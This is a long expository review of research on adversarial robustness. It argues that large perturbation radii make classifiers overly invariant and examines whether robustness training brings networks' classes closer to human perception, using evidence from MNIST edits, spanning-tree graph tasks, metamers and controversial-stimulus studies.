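On MNIST, even the usual radius is too large. The network adversarially trained at 0.3 has 92% robust accuracy at that radius. If people would relabel 26% of digits after some edit within it, then for at least 92% + 26% − 100% = 18% of digits, the network keeps the same answer under every edit even though some edit makes that answer wrong. The 18% is rough because it relies on 50 hand-edited digits and assumes the attack found every weakness. But a classifier that scores in the nineties on this benchmark is almost certainly undersensitive on some digits, and raising its score further would make it worse. Tramèr and colleagues showed people no ℓ∞ edits smaller than 0.3, so the safe range for digits could end anywhere below that.

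On CIFAR-10, the usual radius is slightly too large. If about 7% of the images are invalid, a classifier that always agrees with people could keep the original label on roughly 93%. The best models reach about 74%, still far from the point where the excess radius matters most. Most of that gap is ordinary oversensitivity, and closing it would be progress. Someone who needs the original label to hold for every image, for example to give a certificate its intended meaning, would need a much smaller radius.

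## Why overly invariant models pass the usual tests

The certified digit classifier keeps its answer when people would change theirs, yet it does well on ordinary test digits. This is possible only if the images contain a feature that predicts the dataset's labels and persists under large perturbations, but that people don't use to recognize digits. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature. Such features explain the good scores, and they also bear on whether making a classifier less oversensitive must make it more undersensitive.

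### What the test data leave out

A classifier that is stable at a given radius can fit the training data only if images with different labels are more than twice that radius apart. Yang and colleagues measured a minimum distance of 0.737 between such images in MNIST, so the condition holds at a radius of 0.3. At 0.4, the balls of that radius around at least one pair of these images overlap, but every test digit is at least 0.812 from any training digit of another class.

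The test set has no digits like the edited ones. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost entirely black and white, so Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large version of the dataset might not contain their edited digits.

To do well on new digits, a classifier needs a feature that works beyond its training images. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number predicts the class 8 fairly well in MNIST, where the digits have a standard size and position, but presumably predicts it poorly in handwriting generally, because it also depends on the pen and the size of the writing.

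This count also barely changes under ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.4. A black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white one can fall from 1 to 0.6, but neither crosses 0.5. A person would easily see a new stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, so adding one can turn the digit into another without changing the count.

### A worked example

Tramèr and colleagues built a small artificial task in which one can calculate all of this. Each input has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two main features:

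- x₁ = z/2, so it is +½ or −½. The true label is the sign of x₁.
- x₂ is +1 or −1. It equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise.

The number k describes how the inputs were collected. In the wider world k is large, say 100, and x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Cleaning the dataset removes unusual inputs and lowers k to 1 + α, where α is small. In the cleaned data, x₂ matches the class with probability

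(1 + 1/(1 + α))/2 = 1 − α/(2(1 + α)) ≥ 1 − α/2.

With α = 0.1, this is 95.5%, slightly above the bound of 95%.

A classifier that outputs the sign of x₂ gives the same answer even when an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.99. If x₂ is 1, for example, the attacker can lower it only to 0.01, which is still positive. The robust accuracy at radius 0.99 is therefore 95.5%, the same as the ordinary accuracy.

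The true label is much easier to change. If the attacker subtracts 0.99 from x₁, the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1 becomes x₁ = −0.49, x₂ = 1. Its true label is now minus, but the classifier still outputs plus. Any change to x₁ of more than ½ is enough, so the attacker can do this to every input that the classifier labels correctly. The classifier is wrong on the other 4.5% even without an attack, so its agreement with the true label under attack is 0%.

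The next table compares it with a classifier that outputs the sign of x₁, which is the true labelling.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Robust accuracy at 0.99 | Agreement with the true label under attack at 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of x₁ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.4, the right classifier has the higher robust accuracy. Once the radius passes ½, the true labelling has a robust accuracy of zero, and training for robustness selects the overly robust feature. A test set drawn from the cleaned data can't reveal the mistake, because x₁ and x₂ almost always agree there.

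The full version of the task also has a small share δ of wrong labels, which the proof of the 1 − α/2 bound leaves out. With δ = 1% and α = 0.1, the robust accuracy is 94.5% instead of 95.5%. This is just below the bound of 95%, but it does not affect the argument.

The task also has d other features, each only weakly related to the class, with averages of +1/√d or −1/√d. If d is 10,000, these averages are ±0.01, and changing every weak feature by 0.02 makes them look, taken together, like the other class. A classifier that relies on them is therefore oversensitive. Tramèr and colleagues say that this is true of the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data, but that doesn't seem to follow, because the sign of x₁ predicts the label as well as anything can and no small perturbation changes it. The claim would hold only if x₁ were hard to learn, a variant they mention in passing. As it stands,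 the task allows a classifier that is neither oversensitive nor undersensitive, and a radius below ½ would not rule it out.

### Backgrounds and tints

Photographs have features that resemble x₂. For example, a background often appears with a class without defining it, and a small perturbation can't replace the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied when adversarial training makes a model rely on such "spurious" features, as opposed to the "core" features that determine the label.

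Their analysis of a linear model shows that the norm affects when spurious features improve robustness. An ℓ2 attacker must divide a fixed perturbation budget among the features the model uses, so spurious features help simply by adding to the number of features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full radius, so spurious features help only if they have a larger scale than the core ones, as in the artificial task, where x₂ is twice as large as x₁.

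Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten for the ℓ2 norm and ten for the ℓ∞ norm. One test used pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, with the background matching the bird in 95% of the training pictures. With only their last layer retrained on these pictures, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than an ordinary network when the background didn't match. Six out of ten is weak evidence of an ℓ∞ effect. None of these tests changed only the bird, so they show reliance on the wrong feature more directly than undersensitivity.

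Another of their experiments shows how an irrelevant feature can improve a robustness score. They gave CIFAR-10 photographs a slight tint, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the higher the trained network's accuracy under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. An attack has to overcome the tint even though it has nothing to do with whether a photograph shows a cat.

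Adversarial training doesn't always have an effect in this direction. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, calculated its effect on data with one core and one spurious feature, each normally distributed. When the spurious feature separates the classes better than the core one and nearly always agrees with the label, perturbing the training data increases reliance on the spurious feature in both norms. ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce that reliance when the correlation is weaker, or even when it is strong if the core feature separates the classes better. The experiments use only synthetic data, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real photographs are.

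### Training with rotations, shifts and edited digits

If someone knows that x₂ is irrelevant in the artificial task, they can randomise its sign during training. A classifier that uses only x₂ is then right half the time, so x₁ is the only good feature left. The counterpart for images is data augmentation, which means training on altered copies that keep their labels.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST at radii from 0 to 0.4. For each training digit, they made ten copies, each with a small random rotation and shift, searched for the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of each copy, and trained on the most damaging result. High robust accuracy became harder to reach as the radius grew, which is a good sign because high scores at a large radius require undersensitivity.

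On the digits that people had relabelled after edits of 0.4, these networks agreed with people more often than networks trained without rotations and shifts. But those trained at large radii still agreed with them less often than an undefended network, which did so on only 51% of these digits. The augmentation therefore only partly reversed the drop in agreement caused by adversarial training.

One reason may be that rotations and shifts don't change some overly robust features. Moving a digit by two pixels doesn't change how many of its pixels are bright, so a network can keep using that count. Augmentation removes only the features it changes, so someone has to know in advance which features to change.

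Combining the two kinds of training may also create a conflict. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that in a similar artificial task, robustness to small ℓ∞ noise is nearly incompatible with robustness to rotations and shifts. One feature in a grid is strongly predictive, and shifts of up to three pixels each way can move it to any of 49 positions. A classifier that relies on this feature fails when a shift hides it among the other features, but one that ignores those positions has to use the weak features, which ℓ∞ noise can overturn. A network that recognises a stroke wherever it appears would avoid this conflict, so it is unclear how much of the result applies to digits.

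A more direct approach is to train on edits that change the label. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, used the program of Tramèr and colleagues to edit 500 digits, had ten people label them, and took the most common answer for each. They then added these digits to every round of adversarial training at a radius of 0.3. (Chen and colleagues train against both failures in text.)

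| Training | Accuracy on clean digits | Original label kept under attack at 0.3 | Agreement with people on 100 hand-edited digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, with edited digits in every round | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adding the edited digits to adversarial training raised agreement with people by 13 points and lowered stability by 10. When Rauter and colleagues added the edited digits only after adversarial training had finished, stability fell to 52.1% and agreement rose only to 67.0%, both worse than with simultaneous training. The labels mattered even more than the timing, as agreement dropped to 28.0% when the program rather than people assigned them.

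These numbers don't show that reducing one failure has to increase the other, although that appears to have happened here. The training included only 500 edited digits, against 60,000 ordinary ones. At one point during the same run, the network reached 87% and 76%, but picking the best point by looking at the test results inflates the scores. Perfect scores in both columns are impossible, at least for digits that someone can turn into another digit within a radius of 0.3. It is hard to tell from digits how close a better method could get, because people have to label every edit and the true boundary remains unknown.

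### Spanning trees, where the true labels are certain

*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using a task that an algorithm solves exactly. The input is a graph, a set of points (vertices) with weighted edges between some of them. The minimum spanning tree is the set of edges that connects all the vertices at the lowest total weight. The classifier labels every edge "in" or "out" of the tree.

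When all weights differ, an edge's true label is "out" exactly when it is the heaviest edge on some cycle. Here is a graph with three vertices.

```
        A
       / \
      2   6
     /     \
    B---5---C
```

The only cycle is the triangle, and its heaviest edge is AC. So AB and BC are in, and AC is out.

Dong and Qin use three kinds of edit. Two of them attach new material, in this example vertices D and E joined by an edge of weight 3.

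| Edit | What changes in the example | AB | BC | AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | in | in | out |
| Bridge attachment | D and E attached by one edge, CD, of weight 1 | in | in | out |
| Two-edge attachment | D and E attached by two edges, BD of weight 0.4 and CE of weight 0.7 | in | **out** | out |
| Weight edit | AC lowered from 6 to 4 | in | **out** | **in** |

A bridge attachment cannot change an original label. Any route that leaves the triangle over CD must return over CD, so no new cycle passes through an original edge.

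Two connecting edges create a new cycle from B through D, E and C back to B. Its weights are 0.4, 3, 0.7 and 5, so BC is now the heaviest edge in the cycle and drops out of the tree. Dong and Qin prove that an attachment of this kind changes at most one original label. They keep only attachments that change one, and an independent program checks each case.

The weight edit attaches nothing. The triangle's weights become 2, 5 and 4, so AC enters the tree and BC leaves it.

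The proofs here are about the true labels, whereas the certificate for the digit classifier is about the classifier's own answers. If a model changes its answer on any original edge after a bridge is attached, the change is wrong and corresponds to oversensitivity, while keeping the same answer on an edge whose label did change corresponds to undersensitivity. This setting has no norm or radius.

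### What invariance training did

Dong and Qin's main model is a graph transformer, a neural network that processes all parts of a graph together, trained on graphs with 16 vertices. Even an accurate model of this kind wrongly changes many answers on larger graphs. When it had solved a 64-vertex graph without error, attaching another 64 vertices by a bridge changed at least one of its original answers in 53.3% to 65.9% of cases, depending on the training run.

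Invariance training is meant to prevent this by showing the model each graph with and without a bridge attachment. Dong and Qin tried several versions. One also supplies the correct labels for the enlarged graph, with or without a penalty for changing predictions on the original edges. Another uses only the penalty, and a third makes the network's internal representation of each edge similar in the two graphs. They tested the trained models on 16-vertex graphs with 16-vertex attachments, using 10,000 bridge attachments and 1,000 two-edge attachments. The table gives averages over three training runs for some versions, including the ones with the lowest and highest rates.

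| Model | Wrongful changes after bridge attachments | Response to two-edge attachments | Response to weight edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Labels for enlarged graphs, no penalty | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Labels and a strong penalty | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Strong penalty only | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Similar internal descriptions, weak version | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |
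| Ordinary training, run block by block | 0.00% | 98.1% | 99.5% |

Every invariance-trained model reduced wrongful changes, to between 0.52% and 2.02%, and accuracy on unedited graphs barely changed. But the response rate to two-edge attachments fell to between 66.0% and 79.0%. This loss is far too one-sided to be noise. Out of the same 1,000 pairs, the ordinary model responded where an invariance-trained one didn't in 179 to 354 cases, and the reverse happened in only 6 to 16.

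The model trained with a strong penalty wrongly changes its answer only 2.4 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, but it misses about 32 points more of the real changes. If more than roughly 7% of attachments in use change the correct label, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes overall.

Testing sensitivity only with weight edits would have missed all of this. The response to those edits stayed near 99.5%. Among correctly solved graphs, the share on which a model both ignored the bridge attachment and handled the weight edit correctly rose from 97.0% to as much as 98.9%. Invariance training would therefore have appeared to improve the model without reducing its sensitivity.

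The likely explanation is that every attachment in training was harmless, so a model could satisfy the training objective by becoming less sensitive to attached material in general. Weight edits attach nothing, so this insensitivity doesn't affect how the model responds to them. However, Dong and Qin didn't trace the mechanism inside the network, and their two label-changing tests differ in other ways. For instance, the two connecting edges are always light, while bridges can have any weight in the normal range. The experiment shows that the choice of test can reverse the conclusion, but not which difference between the tests is responsible.

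### Running the network block by block

A block is a largest possible piece of a graph that stays connected when any single vertex is removed. Whether an edge belongs to the minimum spanning tree depends only on the edge's own block. Dong and Qin therefore split each graph into blocks and ran the ordinarily trained network on each block separately, without changing the network's weights.

In the small example, the triangle is one block. It is still a block after the bridge attachment, so the network receives the same input and gives the same answers. The two-edge attachment creates a cycle through old and new vertices, which merges everything into one block, so the network receives the new material along with the old. The weight edit changes the triangle itself.

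This removed every observed wrongful change and kept both responses at their previous levels, as the last row of the table shows. The same approach worked on a related task, finding shortest paths. A network running on whole graphs made wrongful changes on about 6.5% of the graphs it had solved, while one trained to run block by block made none.

Splitting the graph did not undo the effects of invariance training. For the model trained with labels and a strong penalty, the response to two-edge attachments rose only from 68.9% to 73.4%. Most of the loss of sensitivity comes from the network's weights, so showing the network the right part of the graph doesn't reverse it.

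### Is the trade-off forced?

Stability and sensitivity conflict when the perturbation set contains an edit that changes the true label, because a model that is stable across the whole set must miss that edit. The conflict disappears if every perturbation in the set preserves the true label. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that ordinary and robust training then have the same best solution, given unlimited data. The spanning-tree experiment meets this condition, because every bridge attachment provably preserves the labels. Running the network block by block also shows that one model can avoid wrongful changes and still respond to real ones. Invariance training still made the model undersensitive, because its training set lacked attachments that change the answer, so a correct perturbation set is not enough to prevent undersensitivity outside that set.

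An older dispute concerns a different pair of goals, robustness and ordinary accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the two conflict in a simple artificial task, which later inspired the one with x₁ and x₂. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, attributed such conflicts to an inexact definition of adversarial perturbations and proved that a slightly modified definition removes them. A proof about one artificial task can't show that recognising digits or animals has the same structure.

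Making one failure worse does not necessarily reduce the other. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that ordinary networks are both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. They partly blame the usual training loss, which doesn't encourage a network to use all the features that matter. Dong and Qin also tested a simpler network that passes messages along the edges of the graph. Training it on labelled bridge attachments without a penalty raised its wrongful changes from 8.30% to 9.17% and lowered its response to two-edge attachments from 82.5% to 78.9%. The differences are small, but there is no sign that the network became more stable as it lost sensitivity.

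Much of the spanning-tree result depends on having an exact oracle. No theorem determines which edits to a photograph preserve its class, and nobody can split a photograph into pieces that provably don't affect each other's labels. Dong and Qin treat the block method as a reference point because finding the blocks is already part of solving the task. They suggest training on both label-changing and harmless attachments, but they haven't tested this, and it might not help with kinds of edits left out of training.

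Their advice about testing does apply to images. Checking whether training has made a model undersensitive requires label-changing edits of the same kind that the model learned to ignore. For a classifier trained on a norm ball, these are edits inside that ball, and people have to label them. Ordinary test accuracy is a poor substitute for the same reason that weight edits were. It measures whether the classifier can tell an unedited 3 from an unedited 5. These differ by far more than the radius, so even an overly invariant classifier can tell them apart.

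## Whether robustness training brings a model's classes closer to people's

On handwritten digits, adversarial training at a large radius makes a classifier miss edits that people notice. The radii usually used for photographs carry much less of this risk, and several experiments suggest that adversarial training on photographs makes a network more like people. In other experiments, robust networks confidently give labels that no person would. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because robust networks can be closer to people than ordinary networks are and still not be close.

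*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compares people and networks by the sets of images that each treats as equivalent. A network is robust at a photograph of a cat if it labels as "cat" every image that people cannot distinguish from the photograph. The reverse requirement is that people label as "cat" every image that the network cannot distinguish from the photograph. Adversarial training directly promotes only robustness, so experiments are needed to show whether it also helps with the reverse requirement.

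### Different images with the same features

A network's features are the numbers it computes at the last stage before the class scores. The widely used ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. If two images have identical features, the network gives them the same label, however different they look to people.

Jacobsen and colleagues showed in 2018 how to construct such pairs. They built an invertible network, which turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can turn that list back into the image. The network's label depends on only 1,000 of these numbers, one score for each ImageNet class. They combined the 1,000 class scores from one image with the remaining numbers from a second image and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes.

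This classifier performed about as well on ImageNet as a standard ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. A gradient search found similar images for a ResNet-152, which isn't invertible. All these networks had ordinary training.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, ran a similar search on robust networks. They changed one photograph until its features matched those of a target photograph. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the features matched almost at once and the image still looked like the starting photograph, but with an adversarially trained one, the image came to resemble the target. The robust network gave the same result for targets from classes absent from its training data, and when the search started from random noise.

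Some of this follows from robustness itself. If small edits barely move a network's features, no small edit can make them match those of a different photograph. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the ℓ2 size of the change, the robust network's features stayed far from the target's until the limit was much larger than the training radius. But robustness doesn't explain why the larger change looks like the target, since it could have been meaningless noise. This resemblance is the best evidence in their paper for human-like features, although they judged it themselves and tested no participants.

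### Metamers

Feather and colleagues tested human participants with model metamers. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same numbers at a chosen stage of a network. The word "metamer" comes from the study of colour, where two different mixtures of wavelengths look the same if they produce the same responses in the eye's three types of colour sensor.

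To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues started from noise and repeatedly adjusted it to bring the network's activations at a chosen stage closer to those for a photograph. They kept the result only if the activations matched far better than those for two random images and the network put the metamer and the photograph in the same class. Each later stage uses only the output of the stage before, so all later stages match too. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

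For ordinary networks, people easily recognised metamers from early stages, mostly because these still resembled the photograph. Metamers from the last stages looked like noise, and people recognised them at about chance. Every adversarially trained vision network had more recognisable metamers than its ordinary counterpart. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not help, so exposure to noisy images can't explain the improvement. People still recognised the robust networks' late-stage metamers less often than photographs. They also chose from 16 categories, which makes badly distorted images seem easier to recognise than they are.

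Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. An ordinary network therefore seems to be insensitive to many differences that affect how both people and other networks classify images, and adversarial training removes some of this insensitivity.

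Passing the metamer test would prove little by itself. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph is the photograph itself. Failing the test is informative, and all the networks failed it to some degree.

A newer method reverses the procedure by measuring how far an image can change before people notice. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to choose the directions of change, and adjusted the size of the change after each participant's answer. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than in its late ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches people less well at early stages. This doesn't contradict Feather and colleagues' results, because they asked people to name an object rather than to spot a difference. The main experiment didn't include a network trained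 without adversarial examples, so it can't show whether adversarial training improved the match.

### Perturbations that affect people and monkeys

Gaziv and colleagues found that image perturbations designed with a robust network can make people see a chosen animal, while those designed with an ordinary network hardly affect what they see.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues looked for the same effect in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Over six days, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to recordings from 21 sites and used it to design perturbations for each site. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in response within an ℓ2 ball, divided by how much the response normally varies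 between photographs.

Units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the neural sites, while units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The sensitivity measured for the sites is a lower bound, because nobody can compute the worst perturbation for a brain directly. Perturbations with an average ℓ2 size of about 4 could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as it normally did to its most preferred category.

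Guo and colleagues present this as a puzzle because primate vision as a whole seems so robust. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that a system can be robust even if its individual units are not. They assume that the monkey still recognised the object, but nobody tested this. If it did, its brain must represent the object's class across many neurons.

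Their objection seems right, and it also limits how strongly the experiment can support robust networks. Neurons and network units may be equally sensitive even if the animal and the network have different class boundaries.

Later work has the same limit. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on three monkeys, using a model that Reznik and colleagues count as adversarially trained. Nearly invisible changes to images raised the activity of chosen neural sites, often beyond the range that natural images produce, with much smaller effects on neighbouring sites. The model predicted which combinations of sites would be easiest to influence, but overestimated the size of the effect. It evidently captures a good deal about these neurons. But a nearly invisible edit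 presumably doesn't change the object's class, so this kind of control isn't evidence that the model's classes match people's.

### From a goose to a dog without losing confidence

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, searched for undersensitivity directly. Their algorithm, level set traversal, starts from a source photograph, such as a goose, and moves towards a target photograph, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network confident that it shows a goose. Each round has five steps:

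1. Compute the difference between the target and the current image.
2. Compute the gradient, which is the direction in which the network's loss on "goose" rises fastest.
3. Remove from the difference the part that lies along the gradient, and move a fraction of the way along what remains.
4. Make a small correction against the gradient, with a limit on each pixel value, to win back any lost confidence.
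5. If confidence in "goose" has fallen too far below its starting value, stop and return the previous image. Otherwise, repeat.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the difference from the target is (0.3, 0.4), and the gradient points along the second pixel. Step 3 removes the 0.4 and leaves (0.3, 0). This is a serious restriction with two pixels, but an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values and the algorithm removes only one direction per round, so it can usually get very close to the target.

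Balasubramanian and colleagues ran it on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets for each. They tested two designs, ResNet-50 and a transformer called DeiT-S, each in an ordinary version and one adversarially trained at 4/255. The table shows their average distances, converted to ℓ2. The last three columns show the network's confidence in the source class.

| Network | ℓ2 distance from final image to target | Source photograph | Straight line from source to final image | Triangle between source and two final images |
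| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 11 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 4 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 18 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The robust ResNet-50 therefore stays confident in "goose" all the way to an image that looks like a terrier. Two such photographs are typically about 130 apart in ℓ2, so the path runs far outside the ball used in its training. The robust transformer's final images contain visible traces of the goose but still look much more like the target.

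The final image is also a photograph of a terrier with a perturbation that makes the network answer "goose". If the terrier is the starting point, this is oversensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues had already pointed out in 2018 that, without a distance limit, the same image can count as oversensitivity or undersensitivity, depending on the starting photograph. The robust networks did *better* on oversensitivity, since their final images were about four times as far from the target.

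The new finding is that the model's confidence stays high along the straight lines that level set traversal finds between a terrier photograph classified as a goose and a real goose. An ordinary attack can also make a terrier photograph count as a goose, but confidence drops to nearly zero on the straight line from there to a real goose.

The triangle is the best evidence that adversarial training worsens undersensitivity. One of its sides joins two final images, say a terrier and a meerkat, so the images along it are blends of the two with hardly any goose in them. Average confidence in "goose" over the whole triangle was 0.83 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the ordinary one. For DeiT-S, however, the robust version had the lower average. Much of the triangle also consists of blends that people might label in several ways. The results show that a robust network's classes can extend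 far beyond its training ball into regions where people would give another label, but two pairs of networks with opposite results can't support a general claim about adversarial training.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much of image space a network assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

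the set of all images to which the network gives class c with a probability above 90%. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. To sample from the set, they start from an image of random noise, raise the probability of c by gradient steps, and stop as soon as it passes 90%.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal axes, which are the perpendicular directions that account for the most variation:

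participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If three directions have variances of 1, 1 and 0, the ratio is 2²/2 = 2. With variances of 4, 1 and 0, it is 5²/17, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, almost the maximum, and about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The next table shows the results for more robust networks, with the researchers' own judgement of the samples in the last column.

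| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | about 3,060 | noise |
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | noise |
| 60.0% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | recognisable for these two classes |
| 71.1% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | recognisable for these three classes |

Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to an average over classes of about 250 for the most robust networks. This result supports the view that robustness training brings classes closer to people's, but it may exaggerate the effect. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test photographs a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give them 95% or more. The 90% threshold is therefore higher than the probability a robust network typically gives real photographs, and the search has to change the noise further to reach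 it.

### Is the comparison with photographs fair?

The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between networks, because the network's set contains everything it accepts as a cat, while natural photographs are a small part of what people accept. People also recognise cats in drawings, in the wrong colours and with grain added.

Grain alone would not close the gap. Random noise with as much total variance as the photographs doubles the sum in the numerator and hardly changes the denominator, so it raises the ratio from 10 to only about 40. Shrinking every cat photograph to a quarter of the image's area and filling the rest with random static raises it more, though anyone who could make out the small cat would still call it a cat. If pixel values in the photographs vary by about 0.25, the ratio for this collection is roughly 240, about the same as for the most robust networks.

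The ratio also depends on how the images are sampled. A tiny change to noise is enough for an ordinary network to classify it confidently as a cat, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which has a ratio close to 3,072. The network's ratio of 3,060 therefore mainly reflects where the search began. A comparable test on people would start from noise and change it just enough for them to see a cat. Much of the noise would probably remain, and the ratio would be well above 10.

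The dimension of people's classes is therefore unknown, and the remaining gap between 250 and 10 shouldn't count as a measure of misalignment. The samples are better evidence, and they don't depend on a dimension estimate. Even the most robust networks confidently assign noise-like images to most of the ten classes, which people wouldn't do.

Salvatore and colleagues also argue that networks can't become robust unless their classes become lower-dimensional. In their simplified model, where a class is a large d-dimensional ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the class is about (3,072 − d)/6 for small d. This distance is about 510 for 10 dimensions and 470 for 250. The drop from 3,060 to 250 dimensions could explain much of the gain in robustness, but in this model a further drop to 10 would add little.

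### Images on which robust models disagree

Reznik and colleagues avoided noise-like images by using a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images resembling photographs. They used four robust ImageNet classifiers and eight classes, including lion, golden retriever and race car. For each pair of classifiers and each ordered pair of classes, they searched for "controversial stimuli", images that one classifier confidently labels, for example, a lion and the other a race car. Three images for each combination of the six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs gave 1,008 images.

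Sixty people each judged 168 of the images with no time limit, choosing between the two labels. Ten people saw each image, and each person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine about 86% of the time. The four classifiers, each tested on the images made with it, matched people on 48.6% to 51.3% of judgements.

The average agreement had to be 50%, because there are only two options and the two classifiers disagree, so every human answer matches exactly one of them. The four published figures do average 50.0%. Four excellent classifiers, or four people, would also average 50% if someone selected only images on which two of them disagreed. Agreement also stayed near 50% on images that all ten people labelled alike, but this adds little for the same reason.

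The classifiers' individual scores could still have differed. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose preferences matched one of the classifiers, that classifier scored about 86%, and the other three would have had to average about 38%. So the experiment shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the rest, but it doesn't show how close they are.

A cleaner test used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing would give 50%, so the classifiers exceeded chance by a little over half as much as people did. The classifiers agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people.

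Even this figure doesn't describe images in general, because the search picked images that divide robust classifiers and nobody selected for images that divide people. The 17 images also have much in common with the four that guided the search. The gap therefore shows that on some images people largely share an answer that robust classifiers often miss, but it doesn't show how common such images are.

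The experiment also included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training moved the classes closer to people's or further away. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that made this comparison. When an ordinary and a robust network disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust one. When two robust networks disagreed, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image.

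### Whether more robustness means more agreement

Among the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy under attack and agreement with people. If robustness itself brought a model's classes closer to people's, the more robust classifiers should agree with people more. But with so few classifiers, a correlation would have to be near 0.5 to be significant, so they could have missed a modest effect.

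Feather and colleagues found much the same with metamers. Across 26 vision models, robustness correlated with how recognisable the models' metamers were to people (0.73), but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image network, were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers.

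These results suggest that adversarial training brings a model's classes closer to people's for some reason other than the robustness score it produces. Someone choosing between two robust networks can't assume that the one with the higher robustness score has classes closer to people's.

### Near photographs and far from them

Reznik and colleagues suggest that the findings can be reconciled because adversarial training constrains a network only in small balls around photographs. It doesn't directly constrain where class boundaries lie outside those balls, so a robust network may share people's sensitivities near photographs but divide the rest of image space differently than people do.

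This fits most of the evidence, except on MNIST, where robust networks disagree with people even inside the usual norm ball. The perturbations that affected people and monkeys were small compared with the distance between two photographs. The paths from goose to terrier, the samples that start as noise and the images from the generator were not restricted to changes that small.

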